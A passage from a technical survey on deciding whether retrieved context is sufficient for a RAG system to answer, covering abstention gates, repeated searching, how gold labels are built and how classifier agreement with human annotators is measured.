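- For commercial models, where so many calls would be too expensive, one prompt asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. They kept the more probable answer.

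A logistic regression then combines the confidence with the sufficiency label, and the system answers if the score is above a threshold. In the slides by Joren and colleagues, the operator sets the threshold to reach a desired coverage.

With invented weights, and written as the chance of a correct answer, the regression might be

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2 + 3 × confidence + 1.5 × label))

where the label is 1 for "sufficient" and 0 for "insufficient". It gives these probabilities:

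| | Sufficient | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Confidence 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system answers in every case except the one with low confidence and insufficient context. At 0.75, it answers only when the context is sufficient and the confidence is high. A strict gate would answer whenever the context is sufficient and never when it isn't, regardless of how much harm a wrong answer would do. Setting the threshold to *c*/(*b* + *c*) works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so an operator would have to check that answers scored around 0.7 are right about 70% of the time.

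Joren and colleagues compared the combined score with confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the combined score raised selective accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest settings and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at around 70% coverage. Overall, they report gains of 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. Because the baseline already had a confidence threshold, the experiment measures what the label adds to confidence. It does not compare the combined score with a strict gate.

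For Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, the regression gave the label a weight of 0, so the methods with and without the label were identical. Joren and colleagues suggest that because the model was right on only 18.4% of questions, confidence alone could predict most of its errors.

Classifier errors may also have contributed. The labels came from FLAMe, which can misjudge evidence spread across chunks. MuSiQue's multi-hop questions often need such evidence, so the labels may have been unreliable on that dataset even if the context's true sufficiency was informative.

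This policy loses one advantage of judging before generation. The model has to produce at least one answer before it can rate its confidence, so the system spends compute on answers it withholds.

### RINSE as a gate

RINSE doesn't need an answer, so it can save the time spent generating one. In Chen and colleagues' test with 12 generators, it stopped 12.5 answers per 100 insufficient contexts and 7.8 per 100 sufficient ones, and generation time fell by 13.3%.

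The RINSE paper doesn't report how many of the blocked answers were correct, but the illustrative figures allow an estimate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 contexts are sufficient, and the generator's answers are 85% correct on those and 50% correct on the rest. RINSE would stop about 47 answers from sufficient contexts and 50 from insufficient ones. That loses about 65 correct answers and avoids 32 wrong ones, so blocking would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did about twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

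If the operator counts every unsupported answer as wrong, the gate prevents 57 wrong answers and 40 correct ones. It can therefore be worthwhile for a system that must cite its documents but harmful for a general assistant. The result also depends on the threshold, which Chen and colleagues leave to each operator.

The time saving is smaller than it sounds because RINSE itself takes a median of 36.5 ms per question. For six of the 12 generators, that is more than 13.3% of the median generation time. However, the answers in this test were at most 24 tokens long. Most systems write much longer answers, and blocking those would save more time with the same scorer.

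### Searching again

A system can also respond to missing evidence by searching again. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, use the verdict to control a series of searches:

1. A judge model reads the question and the evidence collected so far, and decides whether the evidence is sufficient.
2. If it isn't, the judge describes what is missing, including the entity and the attribute to look for.
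3. The software adds these to the question and searches again, returning up to six documents.
4. A language model picks out the relevant sentences, and the software adds them to the evidence.

If the system has retrieved only the passages about *Parasite*'s director and award, the judge might return "Bong Joon-ho" and "date of birth", and the next search would include both. The loop ends when the judge classifies the evidence as sufficient or after four searches. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on evidence from the system's own searches, with labels from GPT-4o-mini.

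The system's answer exactly matched the correct one on 43.3% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 27.5% without the judge. Taking out the judge removes both the decision to stop and the description of what to search for, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. Each question took 1.6 seconds, about four times as long as with a single search.

The judge requested unnecessary evidence much more often than it stopped too early. It wrongly labeled the evidence sufficient in 6.44% of cases and insufficient in 31.60%. Li and colleagues call the first number a false-positive rate, but the caption to their results describes both as percentages of all cases. If the caption is right, and the searches found every necessary document for about 53% of the questions, as in the main experiment, the judge missed about 60% of the sufficient cases and wrongly approved about 14% of the insufficient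 ones.

Both numbers depend on a rough definition of the correct verdict. Li and colleagues counted the evidence as sufficient if the searches returned documents with all the right titles, but the judge receives only the extracted sentences. If the extraction step dropped the sentence with Bong's date of birth, a verdict of "insufficient" would be correct, but the test would count it as a mistake.

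A cautious judge suits this system because a wrong "insufficient" verdict leads to another search instead of a refusal. In a strict gate, the same error would leave the user without an answer. An operator who reuses a search controller as a gate should therefore set a new threshold, because wrong "insufficient" verdicts are now more harmful relative to wrong "sufficient" ones.

### When more searching makes things worse

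Extra searches take time, and they may also lead the generator to answer when it shouldn't. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *DECLINECRAFT* with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. They built the index from wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Those pages answer 700 of the questions, and the other 300 concern features that the wiki documented only later, such as copper horse armour.

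They ran 27 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 40 configurations in total. The table gives the averages. Correct abstention is the share of the 300 unanswerable questions on which the model acknowledged that it lacked the answer.

| | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two more rounds, if the model wants them | 46.4% | 69.3% |

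One search improved both correct abstention and accuracy. Letting the model search again lowered correct abstention by ten points and hardly changed accuracy. The drop was statistically significant in 30 of the 40 configurations, and no configuration improved significantly. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching further, it answered from a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube.

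Under the decision rule, the extra searches were not worthwhile here. They produced about 6 more correct answers to the 700 answerable questions and about 30 fewer correct abstentions on the other 300. If each lost abstention counts as a wrong answer, the searches are worthwhile only if the ratio of the harm done by a wrong answer to the good done by a correct one is below a fifth. If only 5% of questions were unanswerable, the same changes in the two rates would be worthwhile up to a ratio of about 1.5, before counting the resources the searches use.

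The extra searches also had little chance to help in this test because the first search returned the passage with the answer for 91% of the answerable questions. In the HotpotQA experiment by Li and colleagues, up to four searches found all the necessary documents for only about half of the questions, and later searches often depended on facts from earlier ones. Repeated searching is more promising for multi-hop questions like these than for questions that a single passage can answer.

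Longer context may be part of the reason repeated searching lowers correct abstention. Thakur and colleagues also ran 11 of the models with ten passages from a single search instead of five. Correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with repeated searching. They point out that repeated searching changes the queries, lengthens the context and adds a step in which the model assesses its own evidence, so the experiment can't isolate the cause of the drop.

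*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off with nine models and 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Letting the models search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The computation used per correct response doubled. For OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse as the limit rose to 19.

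In this study even the first search could hurt, whereas in the Minecraft test it helped, possibly because the answers were missing for different reasons. A search that returns every type of horse armour except copper gives the model a reason to doubt that it has the answer. But many of Xie and colleagues' unanswerable questions have no answer in any document, because they concern the future, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. One asks for the capital of Georgia without saying whether it means the country or the US state, which the model can find out by asking the user but not by searching.

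A system should search again only if a document could fill the gap. It needs a limit on the number of searches and a rule for what to do when it reaches that limit. The system built by Li and colleagues then writes an answer even if the judge's last verdict was "insufficient". Thakur and colleagues left the decision to the model that had been searching. A system could instead run a separate classifier on the final evidence and use its verdict to determine whether to answer, but neither study tested this.

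If the gate declines a question, the wording of the refusal matters. Qwen3 32B responded that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide no protection, without allowing for the possibility that it was new. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial, and it made up 13.8% of responses to the unanswerable questions after one search and 17.5% after repeated searching. A gate that skips the generator can instead return a fixed message saying that the documents don't contain the answer, which is all an "insufficient" verdict establishes.

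## Where the correct labels come from

Researchers get gold labels in two main ways. They can take a question with sufficient context, remove or swap some of the evidence, and label the result insufficient. Or they can have people read each question with its context and judge whether the context is enough.

Removing a fact from a context is an inexpensive way to create a pair of contexts that differ in a known way. Such pairs can test whether a classifier responds when a particular fact goes missing. They can't establish that real searches leave similar gaps, or that the altered context is insufficient, since another passage may contain the same fact. People can address both problems by reading and labeling real search results, but this is slow and expensive, and careful readers sometimes disagree. Many datasets mix constructed and human labels.

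### Deletion, substitution and question swap

Chen and colleagues use three constructions. In the *Parasite* example, the sufficient context consists of the director passage and the birth-year passage.

- Deletion removes the birth-year passage.
- Substitution replaces the birth-year passage with the award passage.
- Question swap leaves both passages in place but asks where the director was born instead of when.

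Each construction can leave a clue that lets a classifier predict the label without judging the evidence. Deletion makes the context shorter. Substitution keeps the number of passages the same, but the replacement may look out of place. Question swap leaves the passages unchanged, but the new question may share fewer words with them or have a recognisable style.

Chen and colleagues measured how well each clue ranks the pairs by itself. A useless clue has a pairwise accuracy of about 0.5.

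| Clue | Dataset | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the passage, against unrelated questions | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Words shared with the passage, against questions written as near misses | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.573 |
| Number of passages | IIRC | 0.891 |
| Number of passages | NeoQA | 0.563 |
| Lowest word overlap of any passage | HotpotQA | 0.941 |
| Text of the passages, without the question | HotpotQA | 0.763 |
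| Text of the question, without the passages | IIRC | 0.691 |

A test built from unrelated questions would therefore mostly reward counting shared words. IIRC uses deletion, and counting passages on it beats GPT-6 Luna, which scored 0.813 with the sufficiency prompt. NeoQA also uses deletion, but each question comes with many contexts of between 1 and 120 passages, so the number of passages reveals little about the label.

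In HotpotQA, the replacement passage comes from a different question. It typically covers 4.6% of the question's words, with rare words counting for more, while the passage it replaces covers 44.8%. Chen and colleagues hid this clue by adding the same 20 passages to both contexts, which lowered the clue's score to 0.510. But a classifier that read only the passages still scored 0.743. Whether passages are sufficient depends on the question, so the classifier must have found some other difference between the two kinds of context.

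Clues in the wording of questions are also hard to remove. A language model wrote the questions for the dataset of new Wikipedia articles, and Chen and colleagues then filtered them three times, each time removing the 8% of question groups whose labels were easiest to predict from the question text. A classifier that read only the questions still scored 0.656.

Controlling for one clue can also strengthen another. When Chen and colleagues kept only the NeoQA pairs with equal numbers of annotated supporting passages, the sufficient context was the shorter one in 831 of 832 pairs. The small model with the yes-or-no prompt scored 0.112 on these, far worse than guessing, which suggests it favoured longer contexts.

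### What a classifier learns from easy negatives

Clues matter even more in training data. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained models to label scientific claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. They varied only how they made the examples that lacked enough evidence.

Some models learned from examples in which a fixed placeholder replaced the missing evidence. They recognised placeholders perfectly, but they never chose "not enough information" when the evidence was on topic but inadequate. This held for three model types with five training runs each. On 54 difficult cases that people had confirmed as insufficient, a model trained with unrelated passages identified 22%, one trained with closely related passages identified 69%, and one trained on a mixture of five ways of constructing the examples identified 92%.

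Fine-tuning can also damage a model that starts out well. Qwen2.5-7B found 96% of the 54 cases before fine-tuning, partly because it overused the label, and 1% after fine-tuning on placeholders. An operator who trains a classifier on the negatives that are easiest to produce could get worse results than from prompting a model without fine-tuning.

Rajpurkar and colleagues found a similar difference in difficulty in 2018. Their best model scored 67.6 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote the unanswerable questions. It scored 83.0 when the unanswerable cases paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 when software made them by swapping names and numbers or replacing words with antonyms.

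### When the constructed label is wrong

Harder negatives are more likely to be mislabelled, because evidence that is close to the topic is sometimes sufficient. Two annotators checked 250 of the closely related examples that Qiu and colleagues had constructed as insufficient, and rejected 10.8% of them. In some, the evidence supported or refuted the claim after all, and others were ambiguous or invalid. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their "unanswerable" questions and found that 7 were answerable.

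Removing a sentence marked as evidence doesn't guarantee a gap, because the remaining text may still be sufficient. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed sentences from evidence that annotators had selected for checking claims. People judged the rest still sufficient in 166 of 600 cases from FEVER and 57 of 600 from HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. These rates don't apply to random deletions, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases that three models had classified as sufficient, classified as insufficient or disagreed about.

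*Check-COVID* (2023) makes its "insufficient" examples by pairing a claim with a sentence from the cited abstract that no annotator chose as evidence. But annotators were asked to pick a minimal set of sentences. If an abstract states its main finding twice, an annotator may select only one of the statements, and the other is then labeled "insufficient" even though it supports the claim.

Labels that mark a passage as sufficient can also be wrong. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed yes-or-no questions that all had an answer in their original datasets. They marked 9% of those from TyDi QA and 13% of those from BoolQ as unanswerable. One of these questions was whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, and the passage was about the games but didn't mention Australia.

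### Answer strings and other substitutes

Researchers often check something easier than sufficiency, most commonly whether the correct answer appears in the context. But the answer can appear in a context that is insufficient. If the question asks what year the director of *Parasite* was born, a context that names Bong Joon-ho as the director and mentions the 1969 Moon landing contains "1969" but doesn't give his year of birth. A context can also be sufficient without containing the answer. The running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films are enough to work out that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes, even if the number 558 appears nowhere in the passage.

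The first kind of failure is common in multi-hop data. In 1,796 of the 8,000 MuSiQue pairs that Chen and colleagues used, both the sufficient and the insufficient context contain the answer string, so the check gives the same result for both.

Another substitute is whether the search found every passage that annotators marked as evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) treats evidence as sufficient if it includes a complete annotated set. This is reasonable if the annotators were right. Treating evidence as insufficient because it lacks a complete set is less reliable, since the context may contain the same facts from another page. Chen and colleagues do this when they compare real search results and count those missing an annotated passage as insufficient.

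Datasets of real user questions also contain "no answer" labels that have little to do with whether the evidence contains an answer. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) sampled 100 questions from Natural Questions that carried this label. About 20% weren't questions at all (one was a search for a Mariah Carey tour), and another 4% were vague. A classifier can get these right by recognising a badly formed query.

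### Four datasets with human labels

People play a different role in labelling each of the datasets that researchers use most. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues asked crowd workers to write up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph, each referring to something in it. The gold label therefore reflects the writer's intention more than an independent judgement of whether the paragraph answers the question.

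A second group of workers then answered the questions or marked them unanswerable, with about a minute for each. Rajpurkar and colleagues combined an average of 4.8 responses per question by majority vote, breaking ties in favor of an answer over "unanswerable". The combined responses exactly matched the gold ones 86.9% of the time on the test set. This figure measures the group's accuracy, including whether it chose the right words as the answer, rather than how often individuals agreed about answerability.

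CAsT-answerability began with a different task, in which three trained crowd workers highlighted the text that answered the question in each of 1,855 question-and-passage pairs (Łajewska and Balog, 2023, *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search*). Assessors had rated these passages the most relevant, but all three workers found no answer in 77 of them, and two of the three found none in another 111. A relevance rating is therefore also an imperfect substitute for sufficiency.

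Lajewska and Balog then added five random non-relevant passages for each question and converted everything to yes-or-no labels. The final counts are 1,778 answerable pairs (1,855 minus 77) and 1,932 unanswerable pairs (1,855 plus 77). This implies that a passage counted as answerable if even one worker highlighted something in it, including the 111 passages in which most workers found nothing. It also implies that about 96% of the unanswerable passages are the random ones, the easy kind of negative that models learned little from in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues.

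The dataset also has labels for sets of three passages, where "answerable" means that the set answers the question at least partially. Of these sets, 4,035 are answerable and 504 are not. The best classifier in the paper was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for always choosing "answerable".

The agreement figure for this dataset is the amount of text that all three workers highlighted, divided by the amount that at least one of them highlighted. It was 0.38 on the questions that Łajewska and Balog had also used in a pilot study, where agreement among three PhD students was only 0.25. These figures are a poor measure of agreement on answerability, because two people can agree that a passage has the answer and still highlight different words.

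*PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) takes its questions from peer reviews of scientific papers. Each paper's authors were asked to highlight the evidence in the published version, write an answer, or mark the question unanswerable. They marked 112 of 579 questions as unanswerable. Some of these gaps arose naturally, for example when an author had answered a reviewer in correspondence but never added the answer to the paper.

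Baumgärtner and colleagues describe quality checks on the wording of questions and answers, but no second opinion on answerability. Each label also applies to a whole paper, and the papers average about 12,000 tokens. If a system retrieves five passages from a paper that answers the question, the label doesn't show whether those five are enough.

MT-RAG, the benchmark IBM used for its adapters, consists of conversations that people created, with each question marked answerable, partially answerable or unanswerable. *MTRAG* (2025) reports that every model tested struggled, especially on the unanswerable questions. When Danilevsky and colleagues tested their adapter on five retrieved passages per question, they used labels that applied to those passages, as a test of a RAG system should. The follow-up, *MTRAG-UN* (2026), acknowledges that its 666 tasks probably reflect the biases of the small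 group of annotators who made them and of the one retriever and one generator they used.

### How people judge evidence in fact-checking

Fact-checking researchers have studied these judgements more directly. Atanasova and colleagues removed either a sentence or an optional phrase from the evidence for a claim, then asked three people whether the rest was enough to reach the original verdict. Anyone who said yes also had to say whether this was because the remaining text repeated the missing part or because the missing part was irrelevant.

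The table shows how often people judged the remaining evidence insufficient. The last column covers the 200 cases in each row that three trained models had all classified as sufficient. VitaminC is a set of claims based on edits to Wikipedia.

| Removed text | Judged insufficient, out of 600 | Judged insufficient when all three models had called the evidence sufficient, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
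| Sentence, HoVer | 543 | 156 |
| Sentence, FEVER | 434 | 119 |
| Phrase, VitaminC | 436 | 49 |
| Phrase, FEVER | 407 | 51 |
| Phrase, HoVer | 405 | 55 |

People most often noticed a gap when a sentence was missing from the evidence for a HoVer claim, which usually needs every link in a chain of facts. The models did worst on these cases. They were also poor at noticing missing adverbs, with 21% accuracy against the human labels, compared with 63% for missing dates. Atanasova and colleagues don't break down disagreements between people in the same way.

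The three annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81. This measure corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For comparison, the original annotators of FEVER and HoVer reached 0.68 and 0.63 when they judged the claims themselves.

This is probably partly because the task was easier than judging a live search. The annotators had passed a qualification test and knew the original verdict, and they needed to know what was missing to give a reason. Someone reading retrieved passages has to imagine the missing fact.

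In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned real search questions into claims and asked annotators whether sections of a Wikipedia article supported each claim, refuted it or did neither. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was only 0.361 overall, and 0.522 for article introductions, where relevant information is easier to find.

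Annotators mostly disagreed about whether a section settled the claim. They split between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366 cases, between "refuted" and "neutral" in 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" in only 6,248.

### Why careful readers differ

Some disagreements are mistakes, such as misreading a name, which *VERISCORE* (2024) lists among the reasons its annotators differed. Better training and a second reader can reduce these. The rest arise because annotators disagree about what a reader may add to what the text says, and more careful reading won't remove them.

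Background knowledge is the most obvious difference. Atanasova and colleagues told their annotators not to use any, and judging by the mistakes in the qualification test, this was among the hardest instructions to follow. The crowd workers in Łajewska and Balog's study instead struggled with topics they didn't know. The authors who labelled PeerQA may accept a sentence as an answer when an outsider would find it incomplete.

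Readers also differ in how much inference they allow. In *VERISCORE*, annotators sometimes disagreed when the evidence supported a claim only indirectly and one of them missed the connection. In the Nintendo question, one reader could take the passage's silence about Australia as a "no", while another could say it doesn't answer the question. Partial answers cause similar trouble. The workers who highlighted text for Łajewska and Balog found it highly subjective whether a passage answered part of a question or was merely related to it.

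The correct label can also depend on how strictly someone reads the wording. *VERISCORE* mentions a disagreement over a claim that used "can" when the evidence used "could". A claim in the study by Atanasova and colleagues is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. If the evidence shows only that he revised it, a strict reader would call it insufficient and a relaxed one might not. Thorne and colleagues include the claim that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild, with evidence that the only difference is some added basil. Whether that makes them the same depends on why the person is asking.

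Annotators may also agree that evidence is insufficient but disagree about why. Qiu and colleagues' two annotators agreed 94.8% of the time on whether a case was validly insufficient, with a Cohen's kappa (a similar measure for two raters) of 0.743. They agreed on the type of insufficiency only 54.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.363. This is a risk for schemes with many labels, because a classifier can't reliably learn distinctions that its annotators don't agree on.

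Written instructions can settle some of these differences in advance by stating what the reader knows, how much inference is allowed and whether a partial answer counts. Annotators can also flag the cases they find doubtful. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, dropped to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator was unsure. *VeriTrail* cites the same pattern in AmbiFC, the later version of the dataset by Thorne and colleagues, where agreement was 0.55 for cases that annotators were sure about and 0.21 for the others.

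Łajewska and Balog, however, found no significant relationship between workers' confidence and their agreement, and suspect that confidence mostly reflected how familiar the topic was. Their workers rated their confidence in which text they had highlighted, so the result may not apply to yes-or-no verdicts. An annotation form could avoid the ambiguity by asking workers whether they are unsure about the topic or the evidence.

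## Measuring how well a classifier agrees with people

Once people have labelled a set of cases, an operator can run a classifier on the same cases and count how often its labels match theirs. This count is easy to misread because it depends on how common each label is and how well the people agreed with each other. Joren and colleagues ran the main published check of this kind for sufficiency on their autorater in 2024.

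### The autorater on 115 cases

The evaluation set contained 115 deliberately hard questions from four datasets (PopQA, FreshQA, Natural Questions and EntityQuestions). Many of the insufficient contexts contained closely related information, such as a name from the question. The human labels were based only on the question and context, without the dataset's answer or any model's response.

Joren and colleagues report percentages, which fit 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient cases. For Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt, they imply these counts:

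| | People: sufficient | People: insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Autorater: sufficient | 58 | 4 |
| Autorater: insufficient | 4 | 49 |

The autorater agreed with the human label in 107 of 115 cases, or 93.0%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters had assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Both raters used "sufficient" 62 times, so p_e = (62/115)² + (53/115)² = 0.503, and kappa is 0.86.

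With only 115 cases, the true accuracy could be a few points higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases:

[*p* + z²/2n ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% interval (z = 1.96) runs from about 87% to 96%. It accounts only for random sampling error, so accuracy on one company's documents could fall outside it.

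The same reconstruction works for the other methods that Joren and colleagues tested.

| Method | Sufficient found (of 62) | Insufficient caught (of 53) | Accuracy, with 95% interval | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 58 | 49 | 93% (87–96%) | 0.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 54 | 46 | 87% (80–92%) | 0.74 |
| FLAMe, in chunks | 58 | 43 | 88% (81–93%) | 0.75 |
| Entailment model | 45 | 50 | 83% (75–88%) | 0.66 |
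| Search for the answer string | 47 | 46 | 81% (73–87%) | 0.62 |

The last two methods need the correct answer, so they can't run in a live system.

It isn't clear that the worked example helped Gemini. On the same cases, Gemini made 15 errors without it and 8 with it. If the example fixed seven errors and caused none, the chance of a result that lopsided arising by luck is less than 2%. If it fixed all 15 and caused eight others, that chance is about 21%. The totals are the same either way, so a comparison of two classifiers should also report how many cases each got right that the other got wrong.

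### When insufficient contexts are rare

In this test, 46% of the contexts were insufficient. A system with a good search and a complete index may have far fewer. The table shows the results per 1,000 questions if the autorater still blocks 6.5% of sufficient contexts and 92.5% of insufficient ones.

| Share of contexts that are insufficient | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong | Kappa |
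|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 426 | 35 | 8% | 0.86 |
| 30% | 277 | 45 | 14% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 92 | 58 | 39% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 46 | 61 | 57% | 0.56 |

Accuracy is about 93% in every row, so it doesn't show this. The classifier judges both kinds of context as well as before, but there are many more sufficient contexts for it to block by mistake. The "sufficient" label becomes more reliable at the same time. When 10% of contexts are insufficient, fewer than one in 100 of those that pass are insufficient.

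The 39% is very uncertain because it depends on a rate of wrong blocks estimated from four errors in 62 cases. The Wilson interval for that rate is about 3–15%, so the share of blocks that are wrong could be from 20% to 60%. An operator would need a larger test to decide whether to use a strict gate.

Improving the search can move a system down this table. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, ran four search methods on the same 858 conversation turns and had the language model phi-4 judge whether the retrieved contexts contained the answer. The share of contexts judged to lack it fell from 45.0% with the weakest method to 4.9% with the strongest.

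If sufficient contexts are the rare kind, the distortion goes the other way. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge retrieved contexts for HotpotQA. With one of their search methods, it approved 77% of the sufficient contexts and 17% of the insufficient ones, but only 15% of contexts were sufficient to begin with. The model therefore approved 0.77 × 0.15 + 0.17 × 0.85 = 26% of all contexts, and fewer than half of those were sufficient. An operator who knows both rates can undo the inflation:

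true share = (approved share − 0.17) / (0.77 − 0.17) = 0.15

These rates are less certain than they look, because von Däniken and colleagues counted a context as sufficient only if it included every passage the benchmark marks as relevant.

### Why raw agreement misleads

If 10% of contexts are insufficient, a classifier that always returns "sufficient" agrees with people 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa for 21 language models that judged pairs of finished answers. On MT-Bench, where people could prefer either answer or call a tie, the models' raw agreement with people was 79–85%, but their kappa was 0.38–0.51.

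Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap between percentage agreement and kappa, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one in three, so the 84.9% agreement of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would give a kappa of 0.77, not 0.51. The percentage also excludes every case that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, and models probably did badly on those cases. A percentage can therefore overstate a classifier's agreement with people by excluding difficult cases as well as by ignoring chance, so it is worth checking which cases were excluded.

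Kappa has the opposite problem when almost every case has the same label. In a test of *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating RAG, two annotators disagreed on only one of 30 statements, but their kappa was 0 because one of them had marked every statement as supported. Gwet's AC1 is less affected by such lopsided labels. For two labels, it replaces p_e with 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of cases given one of the labels, averaged over the two raters. AC1 for the same 30 statements is 0.97.

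The simplest remedy is to publish the full table of counts, from which a reader can calculate any of these measures. The table can also show patterns that are lost in a single number. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gives such tables for a model that judged whether quotes supported 70 medical claims. The model's kappa with the two annotators was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as the annotators' kappa with each other (0.85). But every time the model disagreed with either annotator, the model was stricter. A sufficiency classifier that erred the same way would block too much, and an operator could correct this by lowering the threshold.

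A classifier can give the same label on every run and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B was one of the most repeatable models that Norman and colleagues tested, but it also had the strongest bias toward answers based on their position in the prompt. A sufficiency classifier reads passages instead of competing answers, so the equivalent check is to shuffle the passages and see whether the label changes.

### New labels and new judges

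To check the model that graded responses to three-part questions, Mohammadi labelled ten responses (30 parts) by hand in each of three rounds, without seeing the model's grades.

In the first round, they agreed on 28 of the 30 parts, for a kappa of 0.89. Both disagreements involved a correct answer with an unsupported claim added, a case the labels didn't cover. Mohammadi created a label for this, and in the next round agreement fell to 18 of 30 and kappa to 0.45. With clearer rules about what counts as a claim, they agreed on 20 of 30, for a kappa of 0.52.

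The samples are too small to show that the clearer rules helped. The Wilson interval is 42–75% for the second round and 49–81% for the third, and both should be wider because the 30 parts come from only ten responses. The fall after the first round is much larger, plausibly because both Mohammadi and the model found it easy to tell whether a part had been answered but hard to tell whether the answer slightly overstated the material.

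Mohammadi attributed five of the 12 disagreements in the second round to labelling mistakes, three to clear model errors and four to borderline cases. Treating the human labels as correct would have counted all 12 as model errors.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) similarly found lower agreement with finer labels when a model classified how chatbots respond to users who disagree with them. On cases where two human experts agreed, the model matched them 44.9% of the time on a label with four options and 85.2% of the time when the four were merged into two.

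Mohammadi also replaced the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, Claude Haiku handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%, a difference of 10 points (95% interval 1 to 19). When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the figures were 30% and 32%, and the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The first result was already fragile because its interval barely excluded zero, but anyone using only the Haiku judge would have concluded that Claude Haiku performed better.

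A classifier that runs before generation has no answer to check for overstatement, so it can't make the mistake that caused most of the disagreement here. Mohammadi's kappas therefore don't estimate how well such a classifier works. But labeling partial coverage requires a similarly fine distinction, and agreement measured on two labels doesn't show how well the classifier would do on three.

An operator who compares two search engines by the share of contexts that a classifier labels sufficient might get a different result with a different classifier. Kochergin and Konovalov made 258 comparisons of this general kind, between search methods, answering models and conditions. Swapping one sufficiency judge for another changed whether 25 of them were statistically significant, but never reversed the direction of a significant difference.

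A newer judge isn't necessarily better either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four successive releases of the MiniMax models on several sets of human-labelled judgements. None of their nine tests of one release against the next showed a statistically significant difference.

### Checks on newer models

Gemini 1.5 Pro is now two years old, and current models may well do better than 93%. No one appears to have repeated the test with a 2026 frontier model and new human labels of sufficiency. Chen and colleagues tested a frontier model, but they measured its pairwise accuracy, which is how well it ranks matched pairs rather than how often its labels agree with people's.

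Kochergin and Konovalov come closest, with 4,290 contexts labelled "yes", "partial" or "no" according to whether they supported the reference answer. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, two models of about 14 billion parameters, agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.44 on the three labels. Kappa rose to 0.74 on "yes" and "no" alone, partly because this excludes every context that either model labelled "partial".

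The comparison with people used passages from MTRAG, which annotators had marked as relevant or rejected. Phi-4 output "yes" for 59% of the relevant passages and 8% of the rejected ones. The 8% is reassuring, but the 59% is hard to interpret because a relevant passage may contain only part of the answer. The models also received the reference answer, which a live classifier doesn't have.

Their results show why an operator shouldn't use a benchmark's relevance annotations in place of human labels. Among contexts that contained none of the annotated passages, phi-4 found the answer in 28% with the weakest search method and 72% with the strongest. Scored against the annotations, a classifier that correctly approved the contexts containing answers would look worse as the search improved.

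Many studies check their labels only briefly. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) used GPT-5 to label passages as relevant or distracting and compared 50 of its labels with human labels. The labels agreed on all the relevant passages, and fewer than 5% of the distracting passages gave indirect support for the answer. This is encouraging, but even perfect agreement on 50 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate of 93%, and there was no second annotator.

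### A protocol for an operator

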